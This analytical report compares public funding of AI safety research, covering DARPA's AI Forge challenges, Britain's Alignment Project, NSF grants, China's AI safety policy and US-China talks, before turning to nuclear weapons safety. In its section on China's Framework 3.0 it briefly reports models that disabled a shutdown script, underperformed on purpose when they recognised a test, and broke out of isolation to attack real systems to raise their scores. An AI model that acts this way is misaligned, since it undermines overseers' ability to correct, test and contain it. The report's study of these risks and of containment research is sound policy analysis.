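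In March 2024 a DARPA official said that the agency had handed defensive capabilities from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (DefenseScoop, 2024). The handover is evidence that the military found the results useful, but not that GARD achieved the guarantee in its name. The problem remains unsolved, and DARPA is funding research on it again through AI Forge.

DARPA has also started programmes that aim for stronger guarantees. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a $3.7 million contract under one of them, Artificial Intelligence Quantified, to develop ways of assessing when people can rely on AI systems. Kitware lists uses in manufacturing and medicine as well as defence and intelligence. Another programme, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning, a branch of AI whose conclusions people can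 verify by proof. Daigle's *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (2026) reports that DARPA officials think attaching reasoning tools to a large language model, as companies now do, usually gives weak assurance. CLARA, like the neuro-symbolic systems that the New Lines Institute wants, may do little to align today's language models.

Better tests help the armed forces only if they have enough staff to run them. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The office oversees the testing of all weapons, so the cut doesn't show how many people test AI. But the Pentagon was reducing the staff who independently check whether new systems work while paying researchers to invent tests.

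### How AI Forge works

DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of American computer science, announced AI Forge in June 2026. They developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models. In January 2026 DARPA had brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the most important problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists the fifteen challenges that resulted, five each on interpretability, control and robustness.

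Universities do the research in DARPA's AI Forge programme. DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), proposed several awards each year for projects lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. It received nearly 130 responses. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project. It lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so there are no results yet.

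A project is worth more than the limit, which covers salaries and overheads but not cloud computing. *Frontier AI for National Security*, by DARPA's programme manager (Marge, 2026), shows DARPA and NSF providing management and base funding. The other resources it lists include credits for using companies' models, computing power and operationally relevant data. Few universities could afford to run experiments on the most capable models without such help.

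Even so, the programme looks small. Ten awards a year at the first round's limit would cost $15 million, less than 4% of Fox's upper guess at the world's annual spending on alignment. At $3 million each, they would cost $30 million. AI Forge would need to prevent far less damage to pay for itself than the $2 billion-a-year programme in the break-even example, though it can also do far less.

The timetable may influence the research as much as the money does. DARPA gave the explainable AI teams four years, and Intel describes its GARD project with Georgia Tech as lasting four years. An AI Forge team gets twelve months and then has to demonstrate its results to the programme's governing council. A year may be enough to turn a promising method into a working tool, but researchers looking for a new way to detect hidden goals could spend it learning that their first idea doesn't work.

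DARPA expects to invite proposals about every six months, so teams can apply again. But it also revises the list of challenges every six months, and the second list has nine, down from fifteen. A group with a five-year plan would have to keep adapting it to new challenges. Short projects could therefore favour near-term reliability even if the challenges themselves did not.

### Whether companies would pay for the same research

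DARPA justifies AI Forge by saying that the challenges it addresses "lack immediate commercial payoff", so private industry gives them too little money and attention. Marge writes on his slides that "the market will not solve this organically." He says commercial developers aim for speed and usefulness, whereas national security requires trust that holds up under attack.

DARPA separates the military benefit of safety research from the commercial one more sharply than Rosenblatt does. He wants the government to fund alignment partly because it makes better products, whereas DARPA wants to fund research that companies neglect because it doesn't improve their products soon enough. Both can be right about different research, but an official would struggle to use both arguments for the same project, because a method that quickly improved products would need little public money.

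DARPA's premise is convincing for some of its challenges. One is to keep an agent from leaking secrets as it works across different classification levels. Another is to work out how a group of AI agents could finish a mission after an enemy had taken control of some of them. Few businesses have either problem in quite that form.

But many businesses also want to confine an agent, record what has changed since the last version, or stop it mid-task. In McKinsey's survey, security was the main barrier to using more agents, and the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI a commercial reason to study containment. Companies were also studying interpretability, as Delaney and colleagues' count of safety papers showed.

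DARPA does expect commercial interest eventually. It hypothesises that the research will speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies, and hopes to reduce the risks enough for companies to invest in the same subjects. That fits Trout's explanation of why firms do too little safety research, since the returns would come late and no single company could keep them.

Eight companies also helped choose the challenges. Their advice is valuable because they know the most capable systems better than anyone else, but they also have a reason to nominate work they would otherwise have to pay for themselves. DARPA could check for this by asking each company what it already spends on a challenge and whether it would match a grant.

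The companies may also join for reasons unrelated to the research. DARPA tells them that AI Forge will build their credibility in national security and let them help shape the tools for verifying future AI systems. A developer hoping to sell to the Pentagon could value both highly, so its contribution could cost taxpayers less at first. But the developer would also gain influence over the tests that its own products may have to pass.

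### Sorting the fifteen challenges

Two questions about each challenge, as DARPA describes it, decide its place in the following table:

- Would the problem exist even if people could check all of the system's work? If so, the challenge serves near-term reliability.
- Does the problem include work beyond human expertise, research that AI systems carry out on their own, or a system that might mislead its overseers, recognise a test or pursue goals nobody intended? If so, the challenge serves superhuman alignment.

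A challenge serves both if the answer to each question is yes.

| Challenge | What DARPA wants | Serves |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | | |
| Causal explanations | Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predict how they will behave under stress | Reliability (borderline) |
| Long-running failures | Trace a failure to its origin many steps earlier, without access to the model's insides | Reliability |
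| Automated explanations | Explain models on a large scale without convincing but false accounts | Both |
| Agents' decisions | Trace how an agent forms goals, plans and uses tools | Reliability (borderline) |
| Scientific discovery | Judge research by systems that surpass human experts | Superhuman alignment |
| **Control** | | |
| Steerability | Build models that keep to the operator's intent and ask for help when unsure | Both |
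| Provenance | Record where every part of a system came from, including parts that AI wrote | Reliability (borderline) |
| Containment | Limit what an agent can do, on the assumption that it may not be trustworthy | Both |
| Intervention | Correct or pause an agent during a mission | Reliability (borderline) |
| Predictive testing | Predict behaviour in real use, even if the agent recognises tests | Both |
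| **Robustness** | | |
| Training data | Limit the damage from data that an enemy has corrupted | Reliability |
| Adaptive attackers | Resist an opponent that keeps probing for weaknesses | Reliability |
| Groups of agents | Keep a group working when an enemy controls some of its members | Reliability |
| Continual learning | Protect a system that keeps learning from new data | Reliability |
| Measurement | Produce robustness tests that officials can rely on | Reliability |

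Of the fifteen challenges, ten serve only reliability, one serves only superhuman alignment, and four serve both. A third of the list therefore bears on superhuman alignment, which is more than one would expect if a defence agency cared only about near-term equipment.

The share depends on how strictly one applies the second question, because four challenges are borderline. DARPA mentions, as a secondary use, that causal explanations might reveal ideas beyond current human understanding. It wants to trace how agents form goals, but unintended goals are not a central concern. Its provenance challenge covers AI systems that write code for other systems and includes misalignment among the faults that could spread. Its intervention challenge deals with agents that depart from their operator's intent, though the cause may be simple error. If all four counted, nine of the fifteen challenges would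 bear on superhuman alignment.

The second list is harder to classify because GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives only the challenges' titles and a general question for each group. The next table therefore classifies each challenge in two ways, first by its title alone and then by assuming that it keeps the aims of the most similar challenge on the first list.

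| Second-cycle challenge | By title alone | With its predecessor's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Predict emerging failure | Reliability | Reliability |
| Establish causal accountability | Reliability | Reliability |
| Enforce authorised bounds | Reliability | Both |
| Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Reliability | Both |
| Control autonomous research and experimentation | Both | Both |
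| Preserve missions against adaptive adversaries | Reliability | Reliability |
| Sustain secure AI through compromise and disruption | Reliability | Reliability |
| Verify science from systems that exceed human expertise | Superhuman alignment | Superhuman alignment |
| Maintain assurance for a mission over time | Reliability | Both |

Two of the nine relate to superhuman alignment if judged by title alone, and five do if their predecessors' aims are also considered. The share was 33% in the first list, so it could have fallen to 22% or risen to 56%, and the lists don't establish a trend.

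### Evidence against a simple skew

The most forward-looking work on both lists concerns science. The first includes the challenge of evaluating an AI system's discoveries once it knows more than the experts. DARPA wants ways to combine uncertain judgements from people and AI systems, and to test whether the AI judges are reliable. Researchers trying to align superhuman systems have the same problem. The second list also includes this challenge and adds a separate one on controlling AI systems that do research on their own.

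In its containment challenge, DARPA also assumes that an agent's learned goals may differ from what its operator intended, and gives the example of an AI scientist that goes rogue. Its testing challenge is meant to detect deception and changes in an agent's goals, and to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance. NSF describes the research on control as groundwork for keeping people in charge of "future, more capable AI systems".

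These challenges weaken the assumption that superhuman alignment brings a country no private benefit, which was part of the earlier numerical example of a country dividing its money between two kinds of research. A government that wants discoveries from an AI scientist itself benefits from being able to check them, and a commander benefits from an agent that doesn't work against orders.

In that example, superhuman alignment was worth 6√S to the country, so it spent 9. If a private benefit of 2√S raised the value to 8√S, one more unit of spending would add 4/√S, and the country would spend 16. With a fixed budget of 10, it would divide the money equally between reliability and superhuman alignment, instead of giving them 6.4 and 3.6 respectively. A fairly small private benefit can therefore remove much of the skew toward reliability. The lists show that officials see some such benefit, but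 not how large they think it is.

All of the robustness challenges fall on the reliability side because DARPA defines robustness as withstanding deliberate attack. Failures in unfamiliar situations with no enemy present come up mainly under the heading of control. Work on resisting attack may still be moderately useful for superhuman alignment.

The challenges also appear as equals in the lists but may not receive equal funding, so the first awards will be better evidence of the programme's priorities than any list of aims. Each university may submit one proposal for one challenge in each round, and the governing council picks the winners. If most universities proposed work on robustness, or the council preferred it, most of the money could go there. Eleven of the thirteen government sponsors that GovSignals lists are defence or intelligence bodies, and they could reasonably prefer a tool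 for this year's agents to a method for judging superhuman science.

### Civilian grants before AI Forge

A tilt towards robustness need not come from the military. The Federation of American Scientists studied AI grants made by NSF's computer science directorate between 2018 and 2022, which were civilian and had no particular military purpose. It estimated that 10–15% of the money each year went to projects mainly about trustworthy AI. About 6% went to robustness, and about 2% each to interpretability and fairness.

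By comparison, AI Forge's first list has as many challenges on interpretability as on robustness. This is evidence against the idea that a military sponsor will always favour robustness over interpretability more than a civilian one does, though the number of challenges doesn't show how much funding each topic gets, and universities' interests may have changed since 2022.

The Federation searched NSF's public database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", which gave about 1,000 grants a year, and drew 100 at random from each year. Its researchers read the titles and abstracts of these 500 grants, set aside those that weren't about AI, and assigned each of the rest a main purpose: robustness, interpretability, fairness, privacy, improving AI's capabilities, or applying AI to another field. Many projects had more than one purpose, and about 18% of the money went to projects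 that were at least partly about trustworthy AI.

Small samples make the figures for single topics uncertain. Suppose half of the 500 grants were really about AI, all of these were the same size, and five were mainly about interpretability. Interpretability's share would be 2%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. With around 50 AI grants a year, a single grant would move the yearly figure by two percentage points. Totals over several years are therefore more reliable than changes from one year to the next.

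The categories also limit what the study can show about catastrophic risk. The Federation grouped resistance to attack, behaviour in unfamiliar situations and other safety work together, with no separate category for aligning superhuman systems. The study period ends at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and an abstract may leave out aims that the full proposal describes.

Government research strategies made trustworthy AI a priority in 2016 and 2019, and the 2023 update did so even more strongly. Yet the overall share of NSF's money going to this work showed no clear trend over the five years, which may be the most useful finding. NSF's dedicated programmes on trustworthiness received about $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million for AI research. A government's statement that it values trustworthy AI is therefore a poor guide to what it will spend.

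Privacy was an exception. Its share rose from 0.1% to about 5% according to the Federation's summary, and from under 1% to over 6% according to the fuller account. If the total for trustworthy AI stayed level, privacy's gain of about five points would have to come from the other topics. The sample is too small to confirm this, but one popular part of trustworthy AI can grow at the expense of the rest.

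### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain has addressed alignment more directly. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend and on keeping control of those that might not. The institute launched the fund even though the government had changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute that February, which seemed to move it towards national security and crime. The fund's partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026, contributions from OpenAI and others had raised the fund to about £27 million.

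| | AI Forge | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Make advanced AI dependable enough for national security | Solve problems in aligning and controlling advanced AI |
| Size of awards | Up to $1.5 million in the first round | Up to £1 million |
| Partners | Defence and intelligence agencies, NSF and AI companies | Foreign governments, philanthropists and AI companies |
| Topics | Interpretability, control, robustness and, later, assurance | Interpretability and control, but also subjects such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science |
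| Who can lead a project | American citizens or permanent residents at American universities | Researchers in Britain and abroad |

The Alignment Project's broad scope is useful for a problem that may need a new idea. A mathematician who studies how a weak judge can supervise a stronger debater could easily fit within that scope, but when applying to AI Forge would have to explain how the work would help an operator. The institute's own researchers work on this kind of problem too, as in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

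Britain's choice is hard to explain with the simplest public-good model, in which a medium-sized country would leave the work to the United States. One explanation is that the partners share the cost, which would make the project evidence for co-operation more than for unilateral funding. Britain may also gain private benefits, such as influence over international policy and experts who can advise its own government.

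The institute funded alignment research even after its name changed. A security mandate can include research on superhuman systems if the people in charge consider loss of control over AI a security problem.

### Research that experts consider neglected

DARPA chose its challenges with agencies and companies, so it helps to compare them with lists made for other purposes. In 2025 IAPS surveyed 53 specialists, who rated 105 areas of research on reliability and security by importance and by how much progress was possible. They gave high ratings to tests for deception and for awareness of being tested, and to the oversight of AI agents. AI Forge covers both. But the survey did not measure how much funding each area already had, and another public dollar would achieve less in a well-funded area, even an important and promising one.

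Delaney and colleagues come closer to measuring neglect by listing topics that companies would probably underfund. One is interactions between AI systems. AI Forge has a challenge on groups of agents, but it covers only part of this problem because it concerns agents that an enemy has compromised. Agents belonging to different companies could also fail together without an enemy's involvement.

AI Forge's call for provably secure containment is an example of safety by design, which is also on Delaney and colleagues' list. CLARA is a larger effort in the same direction. But none of the fifteen challenges requires the deliberately misbehaving models that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, although a team could build some to test its methods. This gap is surprising in a programme whose aims include detecting deception, because researchers need deceptive models to test their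 detectors.

Other international priorities have moved in the same direction as DARPA's. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of experts in May 2026, takes account of the growing use and abilities of autonomous agents. Six of AI Forge's fifteen challenges mention agents in their main question. This overlap suggests that the military and scientists are currently concerned with many of the same problems. It could also mean that experts everywhere are choosing problems based on the products companies happen to be selling.

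### New money or old

Whether these programmes increase total safety research depends partly on where their budgets come from. At least some of DARPA's earlier AI funding was new money for the agency. In its budget request for 2020, DARPA (2019) reported that Congress had added $25 million for its AI research the year before, and attributed a further increase to new AI programmes. But those sums covered AI research in general, and Congress may have spent less on something else to provide them.

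DARPA's request for information on AI Forge gives the cost of individual projects but not a total. The Action Plan recommended the programme but did not fund it. An earlier proposal, published by the Federation of American Scientists, was for the White House and NSF to name AI assurance as a priority in that plan. An agency can meet such a priority by moving money from other AI research, so the new emphasis doesn't by itself mean a larger budget. NSF is also funding AI Forge while the government has been cutting other science.

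Redirection would matter less if the money came from capabilities research or unrelated subjects. In the earlier example, a reliability programme helped superhuman alignment only if the carry-over exceeded the fraction of the programme's money that was taken from superhuman alignment. NSF's dedicated programmes on trustworthy AI were a small part of its AI spending, and few of their topics were specific to superhuman systems, so NSF had little superhuman alignment funding to redirect.

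AI Forge could still draw researchers away from other work. Each project's leader must spend at least a fifth of their time on it for the whole year, and the team will need students and postdoctoral researchers who can run experiments on advanced models. Some of these people would otherwise have worked on alignment with philanthropic money. Leaders must also be citizens or permanent residents, which makes the pool smaller. Over several years, though, steady grants could pay for training people who would otherwise never have entered the field.

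Repeating the Federation's study for the years before and after 2026 would help settle the question, but a sample of 100 grants a year would be too small. If AI Forge cost $15 million a year, all from NSF's AI budget, that would be about 2% of the budget, or roughly one grant in a sample with 50 AI projects. A researcher would have to classify every grant, include DARPA's own contracts, and ask the winning teams what they would have worked on otherwise.

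## Chinese policy on AI safety, development and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, which makes Britain's change of name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute hard to translate. A Chinese official can use the same word for research on AI that escapes human control and for measures against foreign spies. The shared word makes it easy to combine the two in one policy, but it also obscures how much of the policy concerns worldwide catastrophe.

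The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose between them. The word appears in the name of TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, where the official English is "cybersecurity". It also appears in the title of the committee's main guidance on AI, where the official English is "safety". Ding, translating a state think tank's report in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, avoids the choice by using both words.

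Chinese officials usually pair *anquan* with development. In a 2014 speech on national security, Xi Jinping called development the foundation of security and security the condition for development. The Communist Party has since made "coordinating development and security" a general instruction that applies to food, energy and finance as well as AI. For AI, officials often speak of "equal emphasis" on the two. *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman did so in September 2026, when reporters asked him about American warnings that AI could kill everyone.

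### What "controllable" means

The spokesman also said that China wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase Chinese planners have used since 2017. "Reliable" has roughly its usual meaning here, but "controllable" can mean at least two things.

Xi used "controllable" in two senses in April 2025, when he addressed the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, at a study session on AI. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Earlier in the speech, he had asked for "autonomously controllable" AI hardware and software because he was worried about China's dependence on foreign chips, whose sale another government could block.

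TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, puts these concerns in one list of risks inherent in AI. The list includes models that acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their testers or refuse instructions. It also includes countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, and illegal output, which can result from bad training data or from attackers who bypass a model's guardrails. Chinese law bans much political speech, so a model that criticises the Party and one that explains how to make a bomb may both count as safety failures.

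Keeping AI under human control lowers the risk for every country, whereas a domestic supply of chips is a private benefit to China, and control over speech mainly benefits the Party. These goals also differ in how much work on one helps with another. Training a model to resist jailbreaks can help with both human control and censorship, but building a chip factory in Shanghai does not help align a superhuman system.

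Total spending on *anquan* could therefore be a misleading measure. Suppose a ministry spends 50 million yuan on content filtering, 40 million on secure domestic hardware and 10 million on loss-of-control research. If it doubles the first two and leaves the third unchanged, its total spending rises from 100 million to 190 million yuan. The ministry could truthfully report that it had almost doubled its spending on AI safety, even though the share for loss-of-control research had fallen from 10% to about 5%.

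### Policy documents from 2017 to 2026

The main documents repeat much the same formula, but pay increasing attention to loss of human control.

| Document | Date | Wording on development and security | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | Develop AI vigorously while keeping it safe, reliable and controllable | Barely mentioned, as "robot alienation", a subject for international research |
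| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Equal emphasis on development and security | AI should always remain under human control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Equal emphasis, with innovation as the first priority | One of many possible future risks |
| Politburo study session | April 2025 | Win superiority in AI, and ensure its safety, reliability and controllability | Not named, though Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks" |
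| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Keeps the approach of 1.0 and adds a system for grading risks | Preventing it becomes a governing principle |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Support AI research and computing power, and strengthen risk monitoring | Not named |
| Party recommendations for the five-year plan adopted in 2026 | October 2025 | Coordinate development and security, as a principle for the whole plan | Not named |
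| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Equal emphasis, with innovation as the "first task" | A governing principle, with a detailed list of dangerous behaviours |

The 2017 plan was mainly about growth and aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 2023 initiative, a diplomatic proposal, opposed the use of technological monopolies to disrupt other countries' supply chains, and Framework 3.0 repeats this objection in almost the same words. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) describes itself as a way of implementing the initiative.

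The largest change in wording came with Framework 2.0. In a commentary on the internet regulator's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a "major leap" because its core aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control (quoted in China Daily, 2025). Wang also described the framework as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, so even the strongest official statement about human control paired it with political order.

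Framework 3.0 goes into more detail and warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control. A separate box describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed badly on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of isolation and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The last of these closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. The framework also lists poor interpretability and weak robustness as risks. Interpretability and robustness are two of the three subjects in DARPA's AI Forge programme.

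None of these policies imposes new legal requirements on companies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that Framework 2.0 is not binding, though it may indicate future technical standards and regulations. The amended Cybersecurity Law is binding, but its new clause on AI created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. The Party's recommendations for the five-year plan are broader, listing AI with biology, nuclear technology, space and the deep sea as fields in which China should build up its national security.

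China is developing stronger rules for AI agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over decisions. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the groundwork, a 90-page report in which a standards body sets out 11 threats and proposes eight standards.

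### Institutions and research papers

China has published far more about its principles than about its spending. Its best-known safety institution is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched at the French AI summit in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Its Chinese name describes a research network and puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order. Existing institutions can form a network without much new money, so the launch is weak evidence of a large research programme.

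Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expects a world AI organisation proposed by China to replace the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation might be useful for diplomacy without funding any technical work.

In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI found that Chinese groups had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over the previous six months. Eleven groups wrote a substantial share of them. Delaney and colleagues counted fewer than three a month from three American and British developers. Their count left out universities and used different criteria, so the two figures can't show which country does more, but Chinese output was already considerable in 2024.

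Concordia AI reported growing work on removing dangerous knowledge from models, on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and on tests for power-seeking and self-awareness. There was little work on interpretability, the subject of about a quarter of the papers from the three American and British developers. Removing knowledge from models protects against biological weapons, but it would also be of obvious interest to a government worried about what models tell people. Researchers may also have picked the subject because it needs less computing power or access. It isn't possible to tell from the papers alone why the topics differ, or how much of the work the state paid for.

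In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in advanced models while safety against loss of control was stagnating. This is what one would expect if buyers and governments mostly rewarded protection against misuse. However, Concordia AI measured the models' behaviour, not research budgets, and loss of control may simply be harder to prevent.

### The $8.2 billion fund

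In a June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, Judd Rosenblatt wrote that China had announced an $8.2 billion fund for centralised research on controlling AI, and used it to argue that Beijing understood the value of alignment. If he were right about the fund, China would be spending far more on this research than anyone else.

The figure matches the capital of a different kind of fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which Chinese state investors registered in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan, or about $8.2 billion. One of its main backers was the state fund for the semiconductor industry. Its registered business is private equity and investment management, so its purpose is to buy stakes in AI companies. It could invest in a company that works on safety, but that description doesn't reserve any money for alignment or control research.

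The policy record doesn't support Rosenblatt's description either. Three months after the fund was registered, Xi asked the Politburo for more basic research, tax and spending policies to support AI, and better risk monitoring. Xinhua's summary doesn't mention a fund for control research, although it would have been an obvious example.

The fund's size is another reason for doubt. It is more than 20 times Fox's upper guess at the world's annual spending on alignment, and even spread over ten years it would be about twice that guess each year. Spending on that scale should soon have produced new laboratories, grant calls and a large increase in papers.

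Rosenblatt may have taken "controllable" to mean aligned, when officials often use it to mean that a technology is under domestic control. Either way, the fund is evidence that China invests heavily in its AI industry, not that a government has discovered that alignment pays for itself.

### Does the formula protect safety?

On a hopeful reading, pairing security with development gives safety a permanent place in Chinese policy. Ministries cannot easily argue against *anquan*, because the Party treats it as a condition of growth and powerful agencies support it. The American AI Action Plan dropped the phrase "AI safety", but a Chinese official would find it much harder to drop *anquan*. The formula has also been broad enough to cover new dangers. Loss of control was one risk among many in 2024, and preventing it became a governing principle a year later. Framework 3.0 calls for work on shared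 rules against catastrophic AI risks.

If this reading is right, the Chinese government will probably make requirements on loss of control binding and keep them when they start to cost companies money. It will probably also be willing to delay a profitable model that fails a test for deception, even if the model never produces a forbidden sentence, and to spend some public research money on methods with no immediate use.

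Other observers think safety comes second to growth and political control. Framework 3.0 makes innovation the "first task" in the same sentence that gives development and security equal weight. Sheehan and Singer note the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. In November 2025 Xi led another Politburo session, on governing the internet. According to an introduction to the English translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), Xi seems to see AI more as a help to the Party's control over the internet than as a threat to it.

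If this second reading is right, money will go mainly to content filters, cybersecurity and domestic chips. Rules about human control will stay voluntary or vague wherever they would slow down Chinese companies, and the government will enforce them mostly against products that embarrass it. Research on superhuman alignment will depend on a few interested scientists.

Some of the evidence fits both readings. The May 2026 policy on agents is one example. Even a government that wanted only growth would try to stop agents from deleting files or leaking secrets, because businesses won't buy agents that do. Official suspicion of foreign models is another. China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger the country's critical infrastructure, which is a good reason to invest in defence whether or not he also worries about AI escaping control.

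Chinese officials' estimates of how likely loss of control is may matter more than the formula itself. *AI Safety in China* reports that a state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk from artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* includes a specialist's view that the government has concentrated on spreading AI through the economy instead of backing chosen companies to build general intelligence. Officials who expect AI to remain a useful tool for many years have little reason to fund research on aligning superhuman AI now. Framework 3.0, published after the think tank's ranking, expresses more concern about AI that improves itself, so official estimates may be changing.

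Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". State media have been less conciliatory. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that when American AI leaders called for slower AI development in September 2026, *China Daily* described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. That reaction makes Beijing less likely to accept foreign limits on development, but it could reject them and still fund its own safety research.

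The documents so far are good evidence that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, but poor evidence that they would give up much growth to prevent it. The mandatory standard for agents could be a useful test. If it requires developers to check for deception, hidden abilities and resistance to shutdown, it will support the hopeful reading. If it mostly covers data leaks, malicious plug-ins and illegal output, it will still improve reliability but do less for aligning superhuman AI.

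### Talks with the United States

Beijing was initially reluctant to discuss AI with the Biden administration because it resented export controls on chips, according to a former participant quoted in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. The two governments held a dialogue in May 2024, but direct talks on AI safety then stopped for two years. The governments agreed to resume talks when President Trump visited China in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

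The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks. Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Americans call the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, but its spokesman continued to say "artificial intelligence".

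Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Both governments would gain from preventing these, regardless of their rivalry. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He expects a likely trigger would be an agent breaking into computers in either country.

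Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most co-operation the relationship allows. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides wary of co-operating. An incident channel requires less of them than joint research would, because neither has to reveal how its best models work.

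On 10 November Bessent described plans for exchanges on testing advanced models before release and on preserving human control, as well as the incident channel. He didn't say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Six days later the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

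Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

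Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved, but that they would keep competing for supremacy in AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported the following week that no written statement released after the meeting included the agreement.

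## Armed forces as buyers of safety: nuclear weapons and AI models

Armed forces had to keep nuclear weapons under human control long before anyone asked them to do the same with AI. A nuclear weapon must always detonate when the proper authority orders it to (reliability) and must never detonate otherwise (safety). The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that serves one requirement can work against the other. The American record shows which requirement a military buyer preferred when it couldn't fully have both.

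### Accidents, switches and safer explosives

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to arm it. Parker Jones, a safety engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons also crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

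In 1968 the Pentagon set numerical limits on the risk from new weapons. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal storage and handling, and below one in a million in a crash or fire. If 20,000 weapons each just met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance that any of them would ever detonate by accident in normal conditions would be about one in 50,000.

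Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the weapons' electrical parts, developed a safety system in 1972 to meet these limits. An insulated barrier surrounds the detonation circuits, and two switches called strong links keep power out until each receives a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. The circuits also depend on weak links, parts that fail in a fire before the strong links do, leaving the weapon inoperable. If an accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past each strong link, and the two fail independently, the chance of getting past both is one in a million.

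The weapons laboratories also developed insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely than conventional explosive to go off in a fire or on impact. It has about two thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it and is heavier and bulkier.

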